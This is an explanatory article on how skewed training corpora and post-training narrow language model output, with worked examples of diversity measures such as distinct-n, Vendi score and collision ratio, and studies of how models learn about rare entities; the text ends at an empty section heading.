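# How Skewed Training Data Narrows Language Model Output, and How to Measure It

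## What it means for output to be narrower than its data

A large language model writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Its developers obtain those estimates by fitting the model to a training corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. In any corpus, some facts, styles, groups and opinions appear constantly and others hardly at all. Researchers have often found that the model's output is even more uneven than the corpus, with common material appearing more often and rare material less often or not at all. The effect has several names, including homogenization, mode collapse and "generative monoculture", a term from *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024).

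### How a model assigns probabilities and writes

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has generated so far, it computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(response | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

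Over all possible responses, these products make up the model's output distribution for that prompt.

A user sees only one response at a time, which the software picks token by token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it returns the same text every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, often after a temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities. A single response can't show how much the output varies, so measuring variety requires many responses to the same prompt.

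Training sets the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in each corpus text. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write this as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the corpus to the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A flexible enough model that reached that minimum would reproduce the corpus's proportions exactly, including any skew, so the pretraining objective alone gives no reason for output to be narrower than the data. Real training has finite data and an imperfect fit, so the match is only approximate.

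The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The stages after it go by the name of post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective and changes the data, to a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses.
- Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen kind more probable. Direct preference optimization, a common version, works on the pairs themselves, with no separate model to score responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it.
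- Reinforcement learning has the model generate responses, scores them with a reward, and raises the probability of whatever scores well. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics, from a fixed rule that checks the answer.

Baptista and colleagues formulate reinforcement learning from human feedback as maximizing the expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training. The reward term does not include the proportions of any corpus, so a model can become narrower than its pretraining data even when the training works as intended.

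### Where the skew in a corpus comes from

Most companies disclose little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how many decisions shape a corpus before a model trains on it.

The pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens draws on few sources. Web pages make up 76.1 percent of it, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent. Other corpora are skewed differently. For example, the English part of C4, a widely used filtered web corpus, leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

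The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and filtered out spam, adult content, non-English text, and documents with odd lengths, excess symbols or repetition. This cut the pool by 84.6 percent.

The next step deals with duplication, because popular text appears on the web many times. Of the documents that survived filtering, 67 percent were redundant exact copies. The team deleted these and near-copies, then deliberately reintroduced some repetition. A classifier scored every document for quality, using collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text. In one illustration of the procedure, the bottom 40 percent of documents are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. How often a text appears in the final corpus therefore depends on its classifier score rather than on how many sites copied it.

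How often each topic appears is also partly a design choice. The team sorted web text into 24 topics, trained many small models on different mixtures, and chose the proportions they predicted would give the best results on a set of test tasks. This mixture gave science, mathematics and software development far more than their share of the original web text.

Training data contains much less text in some dialects and languages than in others, and filters can widen the gap. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open pretraining corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, and that C4's list of blocked words disproportionately removes text in that dialect. The multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions*.

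Losses of this kind happen before training starts, so even a model that reproduced its corpus perfectly would leave out the people missing from that corpus. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) distinguishes these gaps between the world and the corpus from the narrowing a model adds by concentrating on the corpus's dominant patterns.

### Five opinions of a book

Output has narrowed when it is less varied than a stated reference distribution, which may be the training data, a human population or an earlier version of the model. Output has shifted when its center differs from that of the reference, whether or not it is also less varied.

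Suppose a corpus contains 100 reviews of a novel. Fifty call the book gripping, 25 call it well written but slow, 15 call it overrated, 7 call it confused, and 3 read it as a satire that most readers missed. "Gripping" is the mode, the most common opinion, and the rare opinions form the tail.

The simplest measure of variety is a count of the options, which ecologists and linguists call richness. Here it is five, and it would still be five if 96 reviews said "gripping" and one review held each of the others. Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. With pᵢ for the share of opinion i,

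H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Each term multiplies an opinion's share, p, by −ln p, which measures how surprising it would be to draw that opinion and grows as p shrinks. For the five opinions the terms are 0.347, 0.347, 0.285, 0.186 and 0.105, which add up to an H of about 1.27.

That figure is hard to read because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Doubling the number of equally common opinions from five to ten raises entropy by only 43 percent, from 1.61 to 2.30. The ecologist Lou Jost pointed out this problem in 2006. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) recounts his argument that a community of N equally common species should score N, which it does if we raise e to the power of the entropy. The result, called the effective number, is the number of equally common options that would give the same measured diversity.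 For the book it is e^1.27, or about 3.6, so the reviews are as varied as if they held about 3.6 equally common opinions.

Ratios between effective numbers are also meaningful. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies the measure to the factual claims in model output and treats a model with twice the effective number as twice as diverse.

Now suppose several models trained on this corpus, each asked many times for an opinion of the novel.

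| Opinion | Corpus | Narrowed model | Shifted model | Narrowed and shifted | Flattened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | 50% | 80% | 15% | 4% | 20% |
| Well written but slow | 25% | 15% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Overrated | 15% | 4% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Confused | 7% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 20% |
| A missed satire | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The narrowed model's output has roughly half the variety of its data. Its most common answer is still the most common one in the corpus, so a user who asked once would probably notice nothing wrong. The loss is in the tail, where the satire reading no longer appears.

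The shifted model has swapped the shares of "gripping" and "overrated". Its output would give a reader quite a different impression of the novel, yet its effective number equals that of the corpus. Entropy depends only on the list of shares, not on which opinion has which share, so it cannot detect a shift. The flattened model has the opposite problem from narrowing. It is more varied than its data but no more faithful, since it gives the satire reading nearly seven times its share in the corpus.

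An effective number from real output is easy to misread. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, because 132 responses listed several metaphors and the rare ones came largely from those lists. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. A figure close to two could mean two equally popular metaphors, but here the river made up 85.1 percent and the rest was thinly scattered among others. Anyone reporting an effective number should therefore report the largest share with it.

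### Errors, and agreement that users want

Neither narrowing nor shift measures whether the output is correct. For the sum 17 + 25, a model has an effective number of 1 whether it always answers 42 or always answers 43. A model that varies among 41, 42 and 43 has a higher effective number but is wrong much of the time. If a few pages in the corpus get the sum wrong, a model that always answers 42 is narrower than its data, but this narrowing is desirable because it removes errors.

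*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* makes the same point about programming, where model output can concentrate on correct and efficient code. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) also argue that homogenization is not a problem in itself, because post-training is meant to make responses less toxic and more accurate, and both changes shrink the set of likely outputs.

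The kind of variety a user wants depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so variation is a fault. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, so a model that always names the same one is needlessly narrow. If a user asks for the number of divisors of 196, the answer should be nine every time, but the method may vary. Users who ask for riddles, gift ideas or opinions want the content itself to vary.

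One request can also call for both agreement and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain. Responses should agree on drug interactions and safe doses but cover a range of treatments. A single diversity score would combine wanted and unwanted agreement, so a researcher has to first choose an attribute, such as the treatments suggested, and then measure variety in that attribute alone.

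### Why the verdict depends on the reference

The labels on the four models in the table come from comparing each model with the corpus. Suppose a survey of everyone who bought the novel finds that 85 percent thought it gripping, 10 percent slow, and 3 percent overrated, while 1 percent held each of the other two opinions. Such a difference from the corpus would be plausible, because people with unusual opinions may be more inclined to write reviews. The survey's effective number is 1.8. Compared with the buyers instead of the corpus, the same "narrowed" model, at 1.9, is very slightly too varied.

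"The training data" can mean more than one distribution. If 40 of the 50 "gripping" reviews are copies of one syndicated article, deduplication leaves 61 reviews, of which 11 say "gripping" and 25 say "slow", and the effective number rises to 4.1. The most common opinion in the narrowed model's output is also the most common in the raw crawl, but "slow" is the most common in the deduplicated text, so relative to that text the output has shifted as well as narrowed.

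Using an earlier version of the model as the reference avoids having to decide which text to count. Peter and colleagues compare post-trained models with their base models on identical prompts. They argue that this understates the full loss of variety, because a base model is already a compressed version of a filtered corpus. That argument is reasonable, but base models also produce more irrelevant text, which can make them look more varied than they are. To guard against this, the researchers extract only the on-topic terms from each response before measuring anything.

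The choice of reference can weaken or even reverse a published result. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reexamined the claim that different models agree with one another too often, using the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models looked strongly correlated when the baseline accounted only for each model's accuracy. When it also accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

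That does not settle the matter in the models' favor, because the estimate of difficulty came from the same models' answers. If all of them share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the baseline attributes to difficulty the agreement that the researchers were looking for. When Jo and colleagues restricted the analysis to OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation among them became indistinguishable from noise. It reappeared as they added more varied models.

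## Measures of diversity and coverage

Real model output is free text, so a researcher has to decide when two responses count as the same before measuring diversity. The five opinions of the novel didn't require this decision because they were already sorted, with a share for each. Measures of diversity give different results largely because they use different criteria for sameness. Some compare wording (lexical diversity) and others compare meaning (semantic diversity).

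Suppose a model gives these four opinions of the novel:

1. I could not put the book down.
2. The story kept me reading all night.
3. Critics have praised the book too much.
4. Its reputation is better than it deserves.

Responses 1 and 2 are paraphrases of each other, and so are 3 and 4. Most readers would count two opinions.

### Counting repeated words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n, one of the most widely used lexical measures, needs only the responses themselves:

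distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The four responses contain 28 words, of which 25 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.89. They contain 24 word pairs, of which 23 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.96. No run of three words repeats, so distinct-3 is 1, the maximum. The only repeated pair, "the book", appears in responses 1 and 3, which express different opinions.

Self-BLEU looks for overlap between responses. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of one text's n-grams also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the model's other responses as the reference and averages over all m responses:

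self-BLEU = (1/m) Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, the other responses)

Lower values mean more variety. BLEU multiplies the match rates for each run length, so with runs of up to three words the example scores zero, the most varied result possible. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so paraphrases count as variety, while "I loved the ending" and "I hated the ending" count as near repeats.

Distinct-n also falls as text gets longer, because long texts have to reuse common words. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a roughly linear decline with length across several conversation datasets. Its remedy, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

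EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different n-grams in the text, C is the total number, and V is the number of possible n-grams. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, 30,000 random draws would produce about 19,000 different words. A text of 30,000 words with 19,000 different ones has a distinct-1 of 0.63 but an EAD of 1. EAD can go above 1 if a text repeats itself less than random draws would.

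The correction works for single words but can have almost no effect for longer n-grams. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets V to the vocabulary size raised to the power n, which gives 900 million possible pairs for a vocabulary of 30,000 words. Random draws from so many pairs hardly ever repeat, so the adjusted score is almost identical to plain distinct-2. A cruder method that works for any n is to draw the same number of n-grams from each set of output before counting, as Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) did with 40,000 in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*.

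### Comparing meanings

Most semantic measures start from embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Mean pairwise distance averages the differences over all pairs of responses:

mean pairwise distance = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

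An ideal embedding model would put paraphrases in the example at distance 0 from each other and the two opinions at distance 1. Two of the six pairs are paraphrases, so the mean distance would be 4/6, or 0.67.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that this average is hard to interpret because it flattens out as variety grows. For a large sample split evenly among N unrelated opinions, it is about 1 − 1/N. Going from two opinions to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

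Chamfer distance averages each response's distance to its nearest neighbor, which makes it sensitive to near-duplicates. In the example, it is too sensitive. Every response has a paraphrase among the others, so the score is 0, the same as for four copies of one sentence.

Another approach uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) gives a pair of responses +1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral relation and −1 for an entailment. The two paraphrase pairs would each score −1. The other four would probably score 0, since a book can be gripping and still get too much praise, which would make the total −2.

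Four unrelated gift ideas would total 0, although a user might find them very varied. The NLI score therefore measures disagreement more than variety. It also doesn't distinguish a range of views from a model contradicting itself. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could not tell which they had found when a model gave contradictory answers about contested values.

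The number of meaning clusters, which is two in the example, is the easiest semantic measure to interpret. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) describes NoveltyBench, a benchmark that uses a trained classifier to group functionally equivalent responses and then counts the groups. The classifier is right about 79 percent of the time. Like richness, this count ignores how common each group is.

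### Effective numbers, with and without categories

Once responses have categories, a researcher can compute their shares and an effective number. The exponentiated entropy from the book example is one version. The inverse Simpson index is another:

inverse Simpson index = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The sum in the denominator is the collision probability, the chance that two randomly drawn responses fall in the same category. For the corpus of reviews, this probability is 0.34, so the index is 2.9, compared with 3.6 for the exponentiated entropy.

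The inverse Simpson index is lower than the other two measures because squaring the proportions gives rare options almost no weight. If the satire reading disappears and the other four opinions keep their proportions, richness falls from 5 to 4, the exponentiated entropy from 3.6 to 3.2, and the inverse Simpson index only from 2.9 to 2.8. A researcher interested in rare options could easily overlook a change that small.

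Both indices need categories, and free text often has no natural ones. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score replaces categories with a similarity function that gives any two responses a value from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The values for n responses fill an n × n matrix K. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

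If each response has similarity 1 to its paraphrase and 0 to the other pair, the rows of K for the four responses are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The eigenvalues of K/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Each ½ contributes 0.347 to the sum, for a total of 0.693, so the Vendi score is e^0.693, or 2. This matches the two opinions the reader counted, while distinct-n was close to its maximum.

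A real embedding model would not produce such clean similarities. If it gives paraphrases a similarity of 0.8 and other pairs 0.2, the eigenvalues become 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score rises to 2.7. If it rates all opinions of novels as fairly similar, with paraphrases at 0.9 and other pairs at 0.7, the same four sentences score 1.8. A Vendi score of 2 from real embeddings therefore doesn't mean that the language model gave two distinct answers.

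Measured diversity also depends on the formula. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measured the variety of 73 website designs in three ways. A version of the Vendi score based on squared eigenvalues gave 12.0 effective designs. The paper also sorted the sites into six types, counting each leftover site as its own type, which gave an exponentiated entropy of 8.0 and an inverse Simpson index of 6.0. All three are legitimate effective numbers, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same method.

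Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, ran an experiment much like the hand-worked example. They had GPT-4-turbo write four sentences using a given set of words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They then replaced some sentences with paraphrases, or made the sentences worse. The table gives average scores, with the first two measures multiplied by 100.

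| Set of four sentences | Distinct-4 | Chamfer distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 93.0 | 20.1 | 2.01 |
| Two pairs of paraphrases | 90.9 | 3.1 | 1.60 |
| Three versions of one sentence, plus another | 89.9 | 9.5 | 1.55 |
| Nonsense sentences | 90.3 | 35.2 | 2.63 |
| Words in random order | 99.9 | 21.3 | 2.04 |

Distinct-4 barely changes when half of the sentences become paraphrases. Chamfer distance drops sharply, but it ranks the two pairs below the more lopsided set, which has three versions of one sentence. Distinct-4 and the Vendi score both put the first three sets in the expected order, but the Vendi score changes more, falling by about a fifth from the first set to the second.

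### Comparing output with a reference

The collision ratio, from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, is one of the simplest ways to compare output with a reference distribution:

R = collision probability of the model / collision probability of the reference

For the narrowed model of the novel, R is 0.66/0.34, or 1.95, so the model has about half as many effective opinions as the corpus. The flattened model has an R of 0.59. The shifted model has an R of exactly 1, because the ratio, like entropy, cannot detect a shift.

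For free text, the average similarity between two independent responses replaces the chance that they match exactly. The result then depends on how similarity is scaled. Rescaling cosines from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] gives unrelated responses a similarity of 0.5. On that scale, the narrowed model's ratio falls from 1.95 to 1.24, although its output has not changed.

Precision and recall measure two different ways output can differ from a reference. In the simplest version, precision is the share of the model's output that resembles something in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that resembles something in the output. The narrowed model has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 97 percent, since it lacks only the satire reading. Both figures are high even though the model has lost almost half of its effective opinions, because this kind of recall measures coverage, meaning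 whether each kind of material appears at all, and not how often it appears.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, take frequency into account. They summarize each collection of text as weighted points among its embeddings and compute W, the least average distance over which the output's weight has to move to match the reference. W₀ is the average distance from the output's points to their nearest points in the reference, and κ is the average distance between two random draws from the reference. Their two scores are

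fidelity = exp(−W₀/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − W₀)/κ)

If every two opinions of the novel are equally far apart, all four models have a fidelity of 1, because they express no opinion that the corpus lacks. The diversity score is 0.63 for the narrowed model but 0.59 for both the shifted and flattened models. This score measures any mismatch in proportions, so a low value doesn't by itself mean that output is less varied.

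A diversity score can still be useful. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that it predicted how accurate a model became after fine-tuning on each version.

MAUVE combines both kinds of failure in one number. Wang and colleagues describe it as tracing a frontier between the model's text and the reference text, which shows roughly how much diversity is lost as fidelity improves, or the reverse. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but a poor score may come from implausible text, missing text or both.

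Even a repetitive model produces varied output when its prompts vary. Guo and colleagues distinguish diversity across responses to one prompt from diversity across responses to many. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) notes that the first does not guarantee the second, because a model could offer a wide choice of replies to each message and still draw on the same few topics every time.

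Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, subtract the variety that is already in the prompts. Their score needs pairs of prompts and responses, a similarity matrix K_T for the prompts and another, K_X, for the responses. With H for the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, and ⊙ for multiplying two matrices entry by entry,

conditional Vendi score = exp(H(K_X ⊙ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n))

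If all four opinions of the novel answer the same prompt, every entry of K_T is 1, its entropy is 0, and the conditional score is 2, the same as the ordinary score. If instead responses 1 and 2 answer a request for praise, and 3 and 4 answer an unrelated request for criticism, the prompt matrix is identical to the response matrix. The two entropies cancel and the conditional score is 1, which means the prompts account for all the variety in the responses.

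The method works with one response per prompt, so Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, could use it to compare open models with training text, where most passages have only one continuation. But it does require prompts that resemble one another. If all n prompts are completely unrelated, both entropies equal ln n and the score is 1 whatever the model writes.

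It also needs a lot of data. When prompt and response embeddings each have 512 numbers, the calculation takes place in about 262,000 dimensions, and Jalali and colleagues' bound on the error grows with the number of dimensions. They offer two less demanding versions, one that keeps only the largest eigenvalues and one based on squared eigenvalues.

### Sample size, embeddings and nonsense

Small samples make output look narrower than it is. Four responses can't show more than four opinions, however many the model might express. Sample size also affects the inverse Simpson index. The four responses about the novel split evenly between two opinions, which gives an index of 2, but that calculation counts each response as a match for itself. Only two of the six possible pairs of responses match, which gives a collision probability of 1/3 and an effective number of 3. This is a better guide to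 the model's diversity than the index of 2, which describes only the four responses.

The Vendi score has the same bias. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes the score of a sample from the score of the whole distribution and averages over ten separate samples. *One Tool, One Taste?* warns against the common practice of estimating uncertainty by drawing items from the sample with replacement, because the resulting duplicates lower the score. Drawing smaller subsets without replacement avoids the duplicates. For any measure, a fair comparison of two models requires the same number of responses from each.

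Embedding models can also distort measurements of diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on the same collections of Wikipedia sentences. With one model, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and how evenly the sentences were spread across them. With another, it was reasonable at both, and with a third, it was good at detecting evenness but poor at detecting number. An embedding model designed to capture writing style could not measure topic variety at all.

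Incoherent text is a bigger problem because it can score as diverse simply by being hard to predict and rarely repeating. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, shuffling the words raised distinct-4 almost to its maximum, and nonsense sentences had a much higher Chamfer distance than sensible ones. Measures based on meaning are also affected, since an embedding model assigns a vector to any string of words.

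Khoriaty and colleagues tried to build coherence into the diversity measure. They give a base model all the responses in sequence and record how surprising the last one is given the others, in bits per byte. The surprise is low if the responses resemble one another. They then multiply it by a coherence factor, which is small when the base model assigns the individual responses low probability. With the small model GPT-2 as the base model, random noise scored 0.04 and coherent text with several themes scored 0.26. With the stronger Qwen2.5-3B, however, scrambled text scored 0.29 and the coherent text only 0.19, so the factor does not reliably prevent incoherent text from scoring higher than coherent text.

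It is safer to measure quality separately, as Friedman and Dieng recommend doing alongside the Vendi score. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculate diversity twice, once over all responses and once over the correct ones. The difference between the two results is the diversity that comes from mistakes. If a model stops giving the wrong answers 41 and 43 to the sum 17 + 25, its diversity falls on the first calculation but not on the second. Open-ended writing has no such check, so researchers have to rely on human or model ratings of quality, which depend on the rater's judgment.

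### Tests against human judgment

Tevet and Berant (2020) ran the first systematic test of diversity measures in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked paid workers to write five different responses to a prompt, then to choose one and rephrase it five times. A good semantic measure should distinguish the two kinds of set. On completions of three-word prompts, the best cutoff on distinct-n classified 68 percent of the sets correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A cutoff on embedding distance classified 81 percent correctly, and one on human ratings 89 percent.

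When sampling temperature controlled the variety, the order reversed, and distinct-n had a rank correlation of 0.91 with temperature, compared with 0.79 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature had mainly changed the wording. They used language models of the GPT-2 generation, and the embedding models they tested are also old.

Their data are still used, though, and Khoriaty and colleagues identified a flaw in them. For the sets meant to be repetitive, workers often chose a dramatic ending to rephrase, so those sets contain unusually surprising text, which distorts any measure based on surprise. Khoriaty and colleagues' own measure classified 85 percent of the sets correctly on the part of the data where it did best, compared with 90 percent for the older embedding distance.

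Zhang and colleagues tested twelve diversity measures against ratings by GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators on 80.6 percent of 70 pairs of sets. For sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, a version of the Vendi score picked the same set as GPT-4o 80.7 percent of the time, while self-BLEU did so 48.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. Most of the gap came from scrambled and nonsensical sentences, where self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o only 27.6 percent of the time. On well-formed sentences, the Vendi score agreed with GPT-4o 80.2 percent of the time and self-BLEU 73.5 percent.

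Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as diverse, so that part of the test largely measures sensitivity to quality. The human check covered only well-formed sentences. On a second task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, the two measures performed almost equally well. The case for semantic measures is therefore strongest for text that may be incoherent or full of paraphrases, and weaker for ordinary fluent output.

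Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues' five trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. In pilot studies, Tevet and Berant found that people give low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets of responses and struggle with sets of more than ten.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also points to an influence of quality on human ratings of diversity. Three people rated each set of five stories from 1 to 5. One training method produced stories with an average quality of 1.8 and a diversity of 3.0. Relative to the other methods, its diversity was lower in these ratings than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that raters were reluctant to call poor stories diverse. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the paper compared only three methods.

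Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures without using human ratings. They built collections of 10,000 sentences and varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order. Averaged over the three properties, graph entropy, which treats the texts as a network, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.82 for Chamfer distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did so much worse that they advise against using it.

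Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found mean pairwise similarity only slightly less accurate than the Vendi score. Their sets had four sentences each, too few for the average to level off, so the weakness may matter mainly for large collections. Su and colleagues also tested only whether collections ranked in the right order, not whether readers would notice the differences.

How well lexical and semantic measures agree depends on what a study compares. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested ways to make creative output more varied and found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 among word-based, embedding-based and model-judged diversity across experimental conditions. Agreement was weaker for individual sets of responses. Word-based scores were near their maximum for sets that the judging model placed at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising up to the top level.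 Guo and colleagues compared six models on five quite different tasks and found a correlation of −0.14 between lexical and semantic diversity. A lexical score may be good enough to rank methods on one task, but it is poor evidence of how many ideas a model expresses.

### Which measure answers which question

For a single prompt whose answers fall into clear categories, the share of responses in each category and the effective number of categories are easier to check than any embedding score. Embeddings are worth using when no one can list the categories in advance or there are too many responses to label.

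| Question | Suitable measure | What to check or report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reuse the same phrases? | Distinct-n or self-BLEU | Equal amounts of text from each source |
| How many different answers does a prompt produce? | Number of meaning clusters, or exponentiated entropy over them | Number of responses and the largest share |
| How often would two users get the same answer? | Collision probability | A separate count of rare answers |
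| How varied is text that has no clear categories? | Vendi score | The embedding model, and a score for human text from the same model |
| Do the responses take opposing positions? | NLI score | Whether individual responses make sense |
| Is output narrower than a reference? | Collision ratio, or a ratio of effective numbers | The same prompts and similarity scale for both |
| Does some kind of material never appear? | Recall | The share of each category, since recall ignores frequency |
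| Has output shifted? | Shares compared category by category | An effective number, to see whether output has narrowed too |
| Does the variety come from the model or the prompts? | Conditional Vendi score | Whether some prompts are similar enough to compare |

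## What pretraining does with common and rare material

Counting names is a simple way to see how uneven a corpus is. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. The counts follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and the great majority are rare.

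Language models have long performed poorly on rare names. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends strongly on how many training documents are relevant to that question. More recent studies examine how this dependence develops during training.

### Frequency as a shortcut

Chan and colleagues asked models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the data. They trained small, 163-million-parameter models on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with a few synthetic sentences that gave correct comparisons. At each stage of training, they checked whether the number of times each name had appeared so far, the order of the names in the question, or the countries'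 actual sizes best predicted the model's choice.

When 0.1 percent of the training data was synthetic, the models first favored the more frequent name, then chose by position in the question, and finally began to answer correctly. The preference for frequent names peaked about 200 steps into training and faded by step 1,000. With less synthetic text, the models continued to choose by position and never began to answer correctly.

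To test whether uneven counts caused the early preference, the researchers selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The preference became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is good evidence that the uneven counts caused the preference, but it isn't perfect, because evening them out meant choosing different documents, which may also have changed the topics.

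The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went through similar phases when trained only on ordinary text. After 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those nine versions, so early knowledge of the answers does not fully explain the model's choices.

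A model that always picks the more frequent of two names turns a three-to-one difference in the data into a complete preference. Pretraining can therefore exaggerate the skew of a corpus. Most of this effect is temporary, but even late in training the small models were more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name.

### New facts about rare entities

Developers often update a finished model through continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on new text. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested whether this works equally well for common and rare entities. They chose 100 people and places, some frequent and some rare in the corpus used to train the first OLMo models, and collected 9,171 up-to-date Wikipedia pages that mention them. They trained three instruction-tuned models on these pages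 and asked the models ten questions about each entity after every pass through the text.

Each answer's score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in it. An entity counted as learned if its average score reached 60 percent. Frequent entities often reached this threshold and then fell below it. Rare entities seldom reached it, and several never did in any model.

The average scores give a less dramatic picture. These are the results for each model at its best point in training:

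| Model | Frequent entities, before → after | Rare entities, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% → 56% | 33% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 63% | 44% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% → 50% | 22% → 33% |

Rare entities gained about as much as frequent ones, but they started much further from the 60 percent line. The study therefore shows that rare entities were behind throughout, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned about them more slowly.

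With the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt, OLMo scored 64 percent on frequent entities and 61 percent on rare ones. The questions about rare entities were therefore only slightly harder in themselves, and most of the gap without the page came from what the model had stored. Mousavi and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power, so the results may not apply to pretraining from scratch.

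### Why the majority pattern can come first

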